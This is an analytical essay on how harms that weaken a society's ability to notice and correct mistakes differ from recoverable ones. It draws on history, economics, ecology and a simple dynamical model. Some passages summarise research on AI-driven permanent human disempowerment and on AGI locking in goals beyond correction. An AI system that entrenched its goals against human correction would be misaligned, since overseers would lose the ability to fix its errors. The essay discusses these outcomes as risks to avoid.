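Whether a harm is recoverable or self-entrenching is a matter of degree. A flood that closes a courthouse for a week slightly reduces correction capacity, but for most purposes it counts as recoverable. The definitions include speed because a correction after twenty years is worth much less than a correction after one year. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, based his idea of corrigibility on the speed and cost of correcting a mistake.

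On August 1, 2007, a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed into the Mississippi and killed 13 people. Federal investigators traced the collapse to steel plates that the designers had made about half as thick as they should have been. Officials told other states to check similar plates, and a new bridge opened after thirteen months. The deaths could not be undone, but the harm was recoverable because engineers, investigators and courts could still do their work as well as before. If the state had punished the investigators for embarrassing it, that would have been a separate harm that reduced the capacity to correct errors.

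A profession's loss of a skill can reduce its capacity to correct errors without being self-entrenching. Suppose radiologists come to rely on software and can no longer read scans well without it. They then notice fewer of the software's errors. But outside researchers can test them with the software turned off, compare their answers with biopsy results and publish the decline. Hospitals can then require regular practice without the software. The loss of skill has not damaged the means of reversing it. That would change if the last doctors able to teach the skill retired, or if researchers stopped using biopsies and treated the software's readings as the correct answers. In the second case, radiologists might score well because they had learned to repeat the software's mistakes.

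It is worse when a government puts its supporters in charge of the country's main broadcaster. Viewers may hear about the appointments on the day, but after that they hear less about how the new managers behave, critics get less airtime, and voters have less reason to punish the government. The takeover therefore weakens noticing, contesting and deciding, both for itself and for other mistakes. How strongly it entrenches itself depends on what other news sources people have. If most people also watch independent channels, the broadcaster may lose its audience and the government may lose the next election. The takeover is much harder to reverse if most people outside the capital have no other source of news. It can also become more self-entrenching later, for instance when the government's friends buy the independent channels.

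The Horizon prosecutions show that a harm can entrench itself without anyone planning it. Each conviction gave a criminal record to someone who could testify against the software, so few people would believe them. Each one also seemed to confirm to the Post Office that its software was sound.

### Who decides what is an error?

The definitions assume that people can tell when something is a mistake. This is easy with a collapsed bridge but often harder in political disputes. One voter thinks a generous asylum policy is a mistake, and another thinks repealing it would be. Someone apparently has to judge between them before anyone can say whether a society is correcting its errors or making new ones.

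Gunn, in *Getting One's Priorities Straight*, objects that experiments cannot settle a disagreement unless people already agree on how to interpret the results. If crime rises after a police reform, supporters may conclude that the reform was too timid, and opponents that it was a bad idea from the start.

A process that works smoothly can also preserve an injustice. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in federal elections. The campaign was open, officials counted the votes honestly, and the government respected the result. Women did not gain the right to vote in federal elections until 1971.

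One reply is to judge the procedure instead of its results. The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue in *The Priority of Democracy* (2007), and in a later book of the same title, that people's interests, morals and cultures differ so much that disagreement is unavoidable. They give democracy the second-order role of choosing among institutions such as markets, courts and bureaucracies, watching how they perform and changing them. As *The Political Consequences of Learning* (2013) explains, they do not claim that democracy does any particular job better than these institutions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing their book, adds that people can hardly ever know in advance which institution will work best, or when changed conditions will make a working one fail.

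Britain, for example, sold off its railways in the 1990s and has since taken many passenger services back into public ownership. Some people think the sale was a mistake, and others think the reversal is. A supporter of Knight and Johnson does not have to decide who is right to see that Britain was able to do both. On this view, correction capacity is the ability to reopen a decision, and an error is whatever people come to regard as one after hearing the arguments. According to *Pragmatist theory of democracy* (2012), Knight and Johnson think democracy is also better than the alternatives at "reflexively monitoring its own effectiveness", because disagreement makes people defend their views and revise them. The losing side therefore has a continuing role. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* similarly argues that under one fixed standard of correctness, people who go on dissenting look simply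 wrong, although their criticism may draw attention to something that others have not understood well.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how people can tell whether a change in social norms is progress without assuming the answer. She proposes looking at how the change came about. If people reached it through learning, by reducing their biases or trying out other ways of living, they have some reason to think it is an improvement.

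Anderson's main case is the end of slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies experimented with free labor after abolition. Freed people contested the terms that others set for them. They ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them, and they partly corrected racist beliefs about Black people. On this view, people who vote or protest supply information as well as pressure, because they report harms that the people in charge do not feel.

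The value of this feedback depends on who can give it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. It adopted literacy and property tests for voting in 1898, and by 1904 the number had fallen below 1,400. Although the new rules came from a functioning legal process, they are a clear case of a self-entrenching harm because the people who suffered most from them could no longer vote against them.

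Anderson's argument also accounts for the Swiss case fairly well. Half the country's adults could not vote on a question that mainly concerned them, so the process lacked the feedback it most needed. A man who voted no in 1959 might answer that women's views should not count, so the argument depends on the moral premise that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But this premise assumes much less than a complete theory of justice, and people who disagree about asylum or railways can share it.

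The reply is weaker when everyone can take part but the same group always loses. In Popper's example, a majority under six feet tall makes the minority over six feet pay all the taxes. Suppose all five steps are open to the tall, who can vote, protest, publish and go to court, and they still lose every time. They may eventually persuade the others, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Calling the tax unjust in the meantime requires a standard outside the procedure, such as equality before the law. Törnberg similarly accepts that experiments can show whether AI agents keep to the objectives people have set, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

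Gunn is also right that a rule for settling disputes does not necessarily produce knowledge. A country that renationalizes its railways may have learned something, or it may only have changed its mind. Correction capacity makes improvement possible but doesn't show that any has happened. Even that possibility requires the losers to stay in politics. *Some Microfoundations for Pragmatist Democracy* (2013) argues that vigorous disagreement does more good where people settle their differences "with votes than with knives".

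The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2013) raises a further problem in *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*. He imagines citizens who face a military threat and vote, after free and careful debate, to suspend democracy for a while. They know the temporary dictator may refuse to leave but consider the risk worth taking. Vermeule thinks Knight and Johnson have no grounds for objecting to this choice, because they trust a democratic public more than experts to choose among institutions. He also finds them inconsistent, because they let a democracy repress its enemies intelligently but forbid it to use emergency powers.

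The definition of a self-entrenching harm gives part of an answer. If the decision by Vermeule's citizens turns out to be wrong, it will be unusually hard to undo, which is a reason against it however well they debated. But they have already taken this into account, and a country that loses the war may not keep its democracy either. So the definition identifies a serious risk in their decision but doesn't prove the decision wrong. They could reduce the risk by setting an end date and keeping a parliament or court in session with the power to enforce it.

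## How the distinction differs from severity, irreversibility and lock-in

Whether a loss is permanent and whether correction capacity falls are separate questions, and every combination of answers has occurred:

| | Correction capacity intact | Correction capacity falls |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reversible, at least on paper | Flash Crash on US stock markets, 2010 | Suspension of elections in Pakistan, 1977 |
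| Loss permanent | Deaths in the Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Khmer Rouge killings in Cambodia, 1975–1979 |

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged, then regained most of the loss within the hour. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the crash in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute because automated trading probably contributed to it. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast.

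The tsunami of December 26, 2004, killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, which had no tsunami warning system. Governments then built one, and when a very strong earthquake struck off Sumatra in 2012, warnings went out within minutes. The deaths were irreversible, but governments in the region could still learn from them. This was harder in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the wave also killed many officials and wrecked their offices.

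In Pakistan, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq seized power in July 1977, suspended the constitution and promised elections within 90 days. In principle, constitutional government could have resumed by October. Zia postponed the vote that autumn and again in 1979, banned political parties, and in 1981 removed judges who would not swear a new oath. Pakistanis could not choose between parties again until November 1988, three months after Zia died in a plane crash. The suspension lasted partly because Zia kept weakening the parties and judges that might have ended it.

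The Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million Cambodians, including most of the country's judges and lawyers, which left few people who could investigate the crimes. The court that eventually tried a handful of the leaders opened its first trial in 2009 and relied on foreign judges and money.

Severity is also separate from whether a harm reduces the capacity to correct errors. The tsunami killed far more people in a day than Zia's first postponement did, and a small town's loss of its only newspaper reduces correction capacity without being a disaster.

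### Option value and what it takes for granted

Economists have explained why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analyzed decisions whose future benefits are uncertain but may become clearer with time. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too readily. The averages leave out option value, which is the advantage of being able to decide later, when more is known.

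Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland now or later, but can never bring the forest back. Farmland earns $50 million in each of two periods. The forest is worth $30 million in the first period. In the second, it will be worth $120 million if researchers find a useful plant there and nothing if they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the researchers will report before the second period begins.

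| Plan | First period | Second period (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Keep it forever | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Keep it now, decide after the report | $30 million | $85 million | $115 million |

Someone who compares only the first two plans will clear the forest. The third is better because the government keeps the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise clears it, which gives the average of $120 million and $50 million in the second period. If the forest is still standing, the report adds $25 million, which is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Writers on investment often use the term instead for the net value of preserving something when learning is possible (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). Here that is $15 million, the amount by which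 the third plan beats clearing now.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the theory to a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of western Mexico. Using partly hypothetical numbers, they assumed that developing the land would bring expected future benefits of about $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. The chance to learn more still added $328 million to the value of preservation, so they concluded that development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million.

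All these calculations assume that the learning will happen. Fisher and Hanemann call it "a very important assumption" that what people learn does not depend on how much land they develop first. This is reasonable for a wild plant, since people discover its uses through research and not by developing its habitat. But the model also assumes that the decision-maker will still be there in the second period, able to receive the new information and act on it.

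To relax that assumption in the forest example, let *r* be the probability that the government can still learn and act in the second period, and suppose that otherwise the forest stays. Keeping the forest for now is then worth 90 + 25*r* million dollars, which is more than clearing it immediately is worth only if *r* is above 0.4.

Now suppose a minister closes the research office to save $2 million, and *r* falls from 1 to 0.2. An accountant would call the closure reversible, because a later government could reopen the office. But keeping the forest is now worth only $95 million, so a sensible government clears it. The closure has cost $15 million and led to the irreversible choice the theory was supposed to guard against. If the same office advises on twenty other forests, similar losses may follow.

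An economist can add *r* to the model. But a government that judges each decision separately, and asks only whether it can undo that decision, will miss the damage.

Waiting can also cause harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses climate policy as an example. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot get back, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Waiting for proof that companies have captured a regulator poses a similar problem, with the added difficulty that the regulator would normally produce much of that proof.

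### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the two definitions essentially equivalent. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts such catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form.

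These definitions set a very high bar for both size and permanence. The capture of one country's regulator falls far short of it, however self-entrenching the capture is.

A catastrophe can also be existential and leave the capacity to correct errors intact. One of Greaves's examples is extreme climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. The loss could be large enough to count as existential. Yet the people who remained might still have good newspapers, fair courts and regular elections. The harm would then be recoverable by definition, even if they never got back what they had lost.

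Greaves also imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future could still happen, so the takeover would not count as existential if "potential" meant the best future still open to humanity. Greaves thinks it should count, and prefers to ask how much an event lowers the expected value of the future. By the same reasoning, a society with a 1% chance of removing its rulers still has some capacity to correct its mistakes, but that capacity is much closer to none than to what a democracy has.

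Extinction is the most extreme capacity-reducing harm, because it leaves nobody to notice or correct mistakes. That loss of capacity is only part of what makes extinction bad, since it also kills everyone alive.

The outcomes described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) include permanent human disempowerment, in which nobody need die. People might stay alive and even prosperous but lose their influence over the course of civilization and any realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not amount to this as long as people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Whether delegation becomes a catastrophe therefore depends largely on how much capacity to correct errors people retain.

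*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. Society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage builds up, so each new disruption is more likely to make the others worse.

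Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance discourages dissent. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. A society with trusted institutions might have suffered heavy losses from the same attack and then repaired the damage, as the hospitals did.

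But harms can accumulate without reducing the capacity to correct errors. Many small factories may poison a river over decades while the courts and newspapers work as well as ever. That capacity can also be lost suddenly, as when a coup disables a country's courts in a day. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds for collapse might lie.

Kasirzadeh recommends centralized control, like that used for nuclear weapons, for decisive risks and a network of oversight bodies for accumulative ones. Each body would monitor one sector and share its findings. The network suits harms that build up across sectors, but it would itself be part of the capacity to correct errors. If the accumulating harms include political pressure on regulators, the oversight bodies may be among the first to fail.

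Bostrom has suggested that people who care equally about all generations should focus only on reducing existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes this, arguing that many other actions could also substantially influence the long-term future. If that is right, a lasting but partial loss of the capacity to correct errors could matter a great deal even if it never led to an existential catastrophe.

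### Lock-in

Lock-in covers any situation that is very hard to change, including some that people could change if they were willing to pay for it. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbors drove on the right. Switching meant altering road signs, junctions and buses all over the country, and about 83% of voters rejected the idea in 1955. Parliament later decided to switch anyway. The cost of switching had locked in the old rule, but Swedes had always been able to discuss it, count the accidents and vote.

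AI might produce a much stronger form of lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever human minds can do) would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values or goals almost perfectly. Institutions run by such systems could then pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. An AI-run institution could avoid this by keeping many copies of its goals and checking them against one another.

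An institution that repaired any departure from its original goals would be very good at what engineers call error correction. For the same reason, nobody could correct a mistake in the goals themselves. The argument concerns what is feasible, not what is likely, and it applies to good values as well as bad ones.

### A good ruler whom nobody can remove

A machine that locks in good values raises much the same problem as a ruler who governs well but whom nobody can remove. If this ruler leaves the press free, publishes honest audits and drops failed policies, people can notice mistakes, find their causes and complain about them as easily as in a democracy. The ruler may even correct more mistakes than a divided parliament would.

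Still, any correction depends on one person's willingness to make it. If the ruler refuses to see a mistake, it goes uncorrected, including the mistake of keeping that ruler in power. Making the ruler unremovable therefore reduces the capacity to correct errors and entrenches itself, even if nobody is worse off that year. The risk also accumulates. If there is a 3% chance each year that illness, flattery or a bad successor ends the good government, the chance that it ends within thirty years is about 60%.

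Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, took this danger seriously. In 1998 he gave the National Assembly the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. The country elected a parliament under a new democratic system in 2008, although many Bhutanese had said they preferred royal rule. But earlier in the same reign, the government had stripped many ethnic Nepalis of their citizenship, and about 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. They had reason to doubt the king's benevolence but could not vote to change the policy.

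The king's reform shows that rule by someone who cannot be removed is not always permanent, but the reform happened only because he wanted it. A country with a good ruler need not hurry to replace them, but it should create a way to remove the ruler while the ruler still agrees to have one.

### Entrenched rights

Constitutional rights are meant to be hard to remove, and this can help protect a society's capacity to correct errors. Repealing the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and the press, would normally take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The amendment might seem to be a self-entrenching harm because it is one of the hardest American laws to correct if it is a mistake. Popper's rule that no majority may abolish the rule of law might seem to be one too. But without some entrenchment, a party that won one election could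 lawfully silence its critics before the next.

The difference is whether people who disagree with an entrenched rule can still challenge it. Someone who thinks the First Amendment protects too much can publish that opinion, organize a campaign and seek an amendment. The rule is slower to change than ordinary law, but it helps people correct almost every other mistake. A ban on criticizing the government hinders correction, because anyone who thinks the ban is a mistake is forbidden to say so.

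Entrenching an ordinary policy has no such benefit, but it need not do lasting damage. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcohol across the United States from 1920. Its opponents could still point to organized crime, campaign and win elections, and they secured its repeal in 1933. An ordinary law might have been repealed sooner, but the amendment did not take away the means of repealing it.

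An amendment that Congress approved in March 1861 would have been far worse, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. It would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Almost four million enslaved Americans had the most reason to object, but they could not vote, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1857 that they could not sue in federal court. The amendment would have protected slaveholders from a correction that was already very hard to achieve.

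Some cases remain difficult. The clause that shields Germany's democratic principles from amendment also protects the country's division into states, which a later majority might reasonably want to abolish. Americans disagree about *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent political spending by companies and unions. Supporters say this spending adds to public debate, while critics say it lets companies buy influence over the politicians who should regulate them. Both sides appeal to the health of democracy, and settling the matter requires evidence about the effects of the spending.

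### Does a captured regulator outrank a pandemic?

A pandemic may kill millions and leave a country's courts, press and elections intact. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If harms that reduce the capacity to correct errors always took priority, governments would absurdly have to worry more about a taxi-licensing board captured by the industry it regulates than about such a pandemic.

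The distinction between recoverable and self-entrenching harms sorts them by the response they need, not by their severity. A harm that leaves the capacity to correct errors intact mainly calls for help, repair and a careful inquiry. If the harm has damaged the people who would hold that inquiry, someone independent of them has to step in, preferably early.

The size of a harm needs its own estimate, which should include the harm from losing capacity to correct errors. Suppose an agency deals with mistakes that would cost $100 million a year if nobody corrected them, and capture lowers the share it corrects from 90% to 50%. The capture then costs $40 million a year, or $400 million over ten years, on top of whatever the companies gain at the public's expense. That is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, but the cost could be far larger if the captured agency were responsible for detecting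 new diseases.

A single event can also require both kinds of response. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, hospitals needed beds, protective equipment and eventually vaccines. Dozens of countries also postponed elections, often for good reasons, and voters needed a new date that the government could not keep postponing.

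## A simple model of recovery and entrenchment

The earlier estimate that a captured agency costs $40 million a year assumed that the agency would keep correcting half the mistakes in its field. A simple model can show what happens if uncorrected mistakes accumulate and further reduce correction capacity. The model's numbers are illustrative. They keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real country.

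Suppose a country makes two serious mistakes a year, such as a badly designed benefit or a faulty safety rule, and corrects a quarter of the outstanding ones each year. The number outstanding then averages eight, because a quarter of eight is two, which matches the number of new mistakes. If the country corrects only a twentieth each year, the number outstanding averages 40, and the average mistake lasts twenty years instead of four.

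If each outstanding mistake costs $10 million a year, the total cost rises from $80 million to $400 million a year, even though the country makes new mistakes no more often than before. A loss of capacity to correct errors therefore raises the cost of every other mistake, including mistakes unrelated to whatever caused the loss.

The increase is slow. In the first year after the correction rate falls, the country makes two new mistakes and corrects about 0.4 old ones. The number outstanding rises from eight to just under ten, and it takes more than nine years to reach 20. Someone who compared the harm just before and just after the change would find little difference.

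If the country later restores the old rate, the number falls back to eight. Nothing prevents this, because the calculation assumes that the mistakes don't affect how fast people correct them.

### When damage wears down capacity

In reality, uncorrected damage can weaken the people who would repair it. Officials who are hiding a scandal have a reason to dismiss their auditors, and a long slump leaves newspapers and courts with less money. Let *D* be the damage outstanding and *C* the correction capacity, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the country can sustain). Their yearly rates of change are:

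d*D*/d*t* = *s* − *rCD*

d*C*/d*t* = *gC*(1 − *C*) − *kDC*

New damage arrives at a steady rate *s*. Repair removes damage at the rate *rCD*, which rises with both capacity *C* and damage *D*. Capacity rebuilds at the rate *gC*(1 − *C*). This rate depends on existing capacity because experienced judges, editors and auditors train new ones, and it slows as capacity nears its ceiling. Damage erodes capacity at the rate *kDC*, where *k* sets the strength of the erosion.

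With *s* = 0.32, *r* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.25, damage holds steady when *CD* = 0.32, and capacity holds steady when *D* = 2(1 − *C*). Both conditions hold when *C*(1 − *C*) = 0.16, so capacity is either 0.8, with damage at 0.4, or 0.2, with damage at 1.6.

The balance at *D* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.8 is stable, so the country returns to it after a small shock. The balance at *D* = 1.6 and *C* = 0.2 is unstable. With slightly more damage or slightly less capacity, repair cannot keep up, so damage grows and erodes capacity, which slows repair further. With slightly less damage or slightly more capacity, the country returns to the stable balance.

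Whether a country recovers or collapses depends on damage as well as capacity. If a purge suddenly cuts *C* from 0.8 to 0.2 while *D* is still 0.4, the country recovers, because there is little damage to hold back rebuilding. It collapses if *C* is 0.2 but *D* is 2.

When *k* = 0, damage no longer erodes capacity, so it is recoverable. The country then settles at *D* = 0.32 and *C* = 1 after any shock that leaves some capacity. A huge disaster takes longer to repair than a small one, but it cannot start a collapse.

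With *k* back at 0.25, more new damage brings the two balances closer together:

| New damage per year (*s*) | Stable balance | Unstable balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | *D* = 0.2, *C* = 0.9 | *D* = 1.8, *C* = 0.1 |
| 0.32 | *D* = 0.4, *C* = 0.8 | *D* = 1.6, *C* = 0.2 |
| 0.42 | *D* = 0.6, *C* = 0.7 | *D* = 1.4, *C* = 0.3 |
| 0.48 | *D* = 0.8, *C* = 0.6 | *D* = 1.2, *C* = 0.4 |

At *s* = 0.5 the two balance points merge, and above that no balance exists, because *C*(1 − *C*) cannot exceed a quarter. In general the limit is *rg*/(4*k*), so faster repair or rebuilding raises it and stronger erosion lowers it. A country at *s* = 0.48 might look fairly healthy, with capacity at 0.6, but a 5% increase in new damage would push it over the limit.

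### Why stopping new damage may not be enough

Suppose a coup leaves the country with *D* = 4.5 and *C* = 0.1, and a reforming government then stops all new damage, so that *s* = 0. The remaining capacity repairs some of the old damage, but there is so much damage that it erodes capacity faster than capacity can rebuild. *C* dwindles toward zero, and *D* stops falling at about 3.75, leaving the country unable to repair the rest.

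Stopping new damage does work after a milder collapse. At *D* = 1.8 and *C* = 0.15, the country keeps declining if *s* stays at 0.32 but recovers if *s* drops to zero. With no new damage and these values of *r*, *g* and *k*, the country always recovers if *D* is below 2 and some capacity is left. If *D* is above 2, it recovers only if *C* is above (√(*D*/2) − 1)². For *D* = 4.5, this threshold is 0.25.

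Outsiders can lift the country over the threshold, for example by paying for newspapers or training auditors. If they raise *C* from 0.1 to 0.4, the country recovers, but capacity first falls back to about 0.1 over six years because the old damage is still eroding it. By then *D* has fallen to about 1.8, so capacity can start growing, and it passes 0.5 after about sixteen years. A donor who evaluated the program in its sixth year would probably conclude that it had failed.

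A steady supply of capacity from outside can allow recovery even if new damage continues. With *s* still at 0.32, adding more than 0.08 units of capacity every year removes the unstable balance, so the country eventually recovers from any collapse. As with any substitute, this works only if the damage cannot cut off the supply.

### Tipping points in ecology

Ecologists have studied such traps for half a century. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) defined a system's domain of attraction as the range of conditions from which it stays near a given balance. He distinguished stability, how quickly a system returns to its balance after a disturbance, from resilience, how much disturbance it can absorb and still persist. The shrinking gap between the two balances in the table above is a loss of resilience in this sense.

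Some of Holling's examples come from the Great Lakes. Before 1930, people fished intensively for herring in Lake Erie and whitefish in Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Fishing later eased, but neither population showed signs of returning to its old level. In Lake Michigan, the yearly catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, yet the fish were almost gone by the 1950s. The sea lamprey, an invading predator, may have triggered the collapse. Holling thought that decades of fishing had already made the trout so vulnerable that some other unexpected event would have done the same.

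A system may also need much better conditions to recover than it had when it collapsed, which ecologists call hysteresis. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes shallow lakes where water plants keep the water clear and also need clear water to grow. Fertilizer and sewage feed algae until the water turns murky and the plants die. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants around 1970. They returned in the 1990s, when phosphorus was well below the level at which they had disappeared. If nutrient levels are not too high, lake managers can take a shortcut by removing most of the fish for a while. Fish stir up mud and eat the tiny animals that graze on algae, so removing them can bring back clear water permanently. Removing fish changes the lake's state directly, like donors raising *C*, whereas cutting pollution is more like lowering *s*.

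Holling noticed that the heavily disturbed systems that recovered fully were mostly open ones, which plants or animals could reinvade from elsewhere. People can also reintroduce them. By 1933, disease and a hurricane had wiped out the eelgrass in Virginia's coastal lagoons. The water was good enough to support eelgrass, but it didn't return for decades, mainly because too few seeds arrived. Orth, Lefcheck and colleagues (2020) report in *Restoration of seagrass habitat leads to rapid recovery of coastal ecosystem services* that researchers and volunteers scattered 74.5 million seeds over 213 hectares, and that the eelgrass then spread to 3,612 hectares by itself.

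Tipping points may be rarer than these cases suggest, even in shallow lakes, which ecologists generally regard as the best example. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, studied 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. Nutrient levels explained more than 80% of the variation in five-year averages of a standard measure of algae. The pattern matched simulated lakes without alternative stable states. Scheffer and colleagues had themselves warned that finding a self-reinforcing process does not prove that a system has two stable states, since a weak process may only make the system respond somewhat more steeply to changing conditions. Similarly, evidence that a captured broadcaster protects itself from criticism does not show that a country is near a point of no return.

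### Similar models of reliance on AI

Several researchers have recently used this kind of mathematics to study people who rely on AI. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and try out solutions. In the model, people maintain this ability by using it, and it declines if AI does the exploring for them. After a long enough decline, taking the AI away does not restore the ability, but apprenticeships or protected practice can if they raise it above a threshold.

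The trap depends on Battu's assumption that rebuilding has increasing returns, meaning that a group with good mentors and routines gains more from an hour of practice than a group that has lost them. If returns diminish instead, recovery is smooth. The main effect also reverses if the AI makes people explore more, for instance by offering competing hypotheses for them to test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the healthy balance disappears under some conditions, but its model allows AI to improve human thinking too. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) also points out that, in one model, AI makes shared knowledge collapse only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs.

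In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use another model to estimate the threshold. They conclude that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. By their own measure, GPT-4 was already slightly above that level in March 2023. They used a single observed decline in each of four fields to estimate how fast people forget, and they acknowledge that this leaves no data for testing the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but those scores changed gradually, so the scores cannot confirm a sudden collapse.

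Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates that institutions that hand decisions to AI will reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years. The equation for institutional capacity has terms for erosion and disuse but none for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. The decline is therefore an assumption of the model. Only its timing is calculated, and that depends on decay rates borrowed from studies of outsourcing and individual skills.

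### What the model leaves out

A single number cannot fully represent correction capacity, because strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) needed two dimensions to describe how countries' political systems changed between 1900 and 2021. They also found that the stable regions moved. Early in the twentieth century, many monarchies and colonies occupied a fairly stable region between democracy and autocracy, but that region had dissolved by mid-century. Only the democratic region lasted throughout. A threshold estimated from one period may therefore be wrong for the next.

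Nobody knows where the thresholds are for a real society, or whether there are any. In principle, slow recovery from small shocks could be a warning. In the model, the effects of a small shock halve about every three years when *s* is 0.32, but take almost ten years to halve when *s* is 0.48. Real data are much noisier. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* examined long-term records from nine lakes and found that most warning signals performed poorly. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* (2022), a review of models that combine ecosystems with human behavior, reports that people's reactions can hide the usual signals. In many of those models, however, social data predicted shifts better than environmental data did.

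People also anticipate damage and resist it, but in the equations damage can only wear them down. In Malawi, for example, the altered tally sheets increased the pressure for correction for a while, which would make *k* negative. Officials who want to escape scrutiny may also move against auditors before there is any scandal to hide. The equations include nothing that would end a collapse from within, but real rulers die, quarrel with their allies and run out of money, and some countries have recovered from authoritarian turns.

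## Two earlier rules built on the distinction: constitutional review and technology choice

Nobody can measure how close a society is to losing its capacity to correct errors, so officials need rules that work without that knowledge. American judges have had such a rule since 1938 for laws that interfere with voting, the press or political organizing. David Collingridge proposed another in 1980 for technologies whose harms nobody can yet foresee.

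### A footnote to a case about milk

In 1923 the US Congress banned the shipment across state lines of filled milk, a cheap condensed milk with vegetable oil in place of the milk fat. Congress declared the product unhealthy and a fraud on the public. Filled milk apparently tasted the same as ordinary condensed milk, and Strauss (2010) writes in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?* that it is easy to see the ban as a favor to the condensed milk industry. A manufacturer challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938).

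For about forty years the Court had been striking down minimum wages, limits on working hours and other economic laws. It largely stopped in 1937, after President Franklin Roosevelt won reelection by a record margin and tried to add sympathetic justices. Historians disagree about whether this pressure caused the change. In the milk case, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that judges should presume that legislators had a reasonable factual basis for an ordinary commercial law. A company that disliked such a law would have to persuade legislators to change it.

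In the fourth footnote of his opinion, Stone described laws that might deserve less trust. One paragraph covers laws that seem to violate a specific constitutional prohibition, such as those in the Bill of Rights. Another covers laws that restrict "those political processes which can ordinarily be expected to bring about repeal" of bad legislation. His examples were limits on voting, restraints on the spread of information, interference with political organizations and bans on peaceful assembly. In the last paragraph, he suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may also stop those processes from working. Stone wrote that the Court didn't need to settle any of this yet, and only four of the nine justices agreed to the footnote.

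The footnote's reasoning is close to the distinction between recoverable and self-entrenching harms, and it came seven years before Popper's book. As Strauss explains, the reasoning assumes that politics normally corrects itself because bad laws make people angry, but that this works only while those people can still speak, organize and vote.

The wording of the footnote's drafts was even closer to this distinction. Stone's law clerk, Louis Lusky, first wrote that someone challenging a statute might bear "a lighter burden" if the statute could hamper "the corrective political processes" that usually get unwise laws repealed. Linzer's *The Carolene Products footnote and the preferred position of individual rights* reports that Stone rewrote the sentence but kept the phrase "corrective political processes" in the draft he sent to his colleagues. The published footnote omits the word "corrective".

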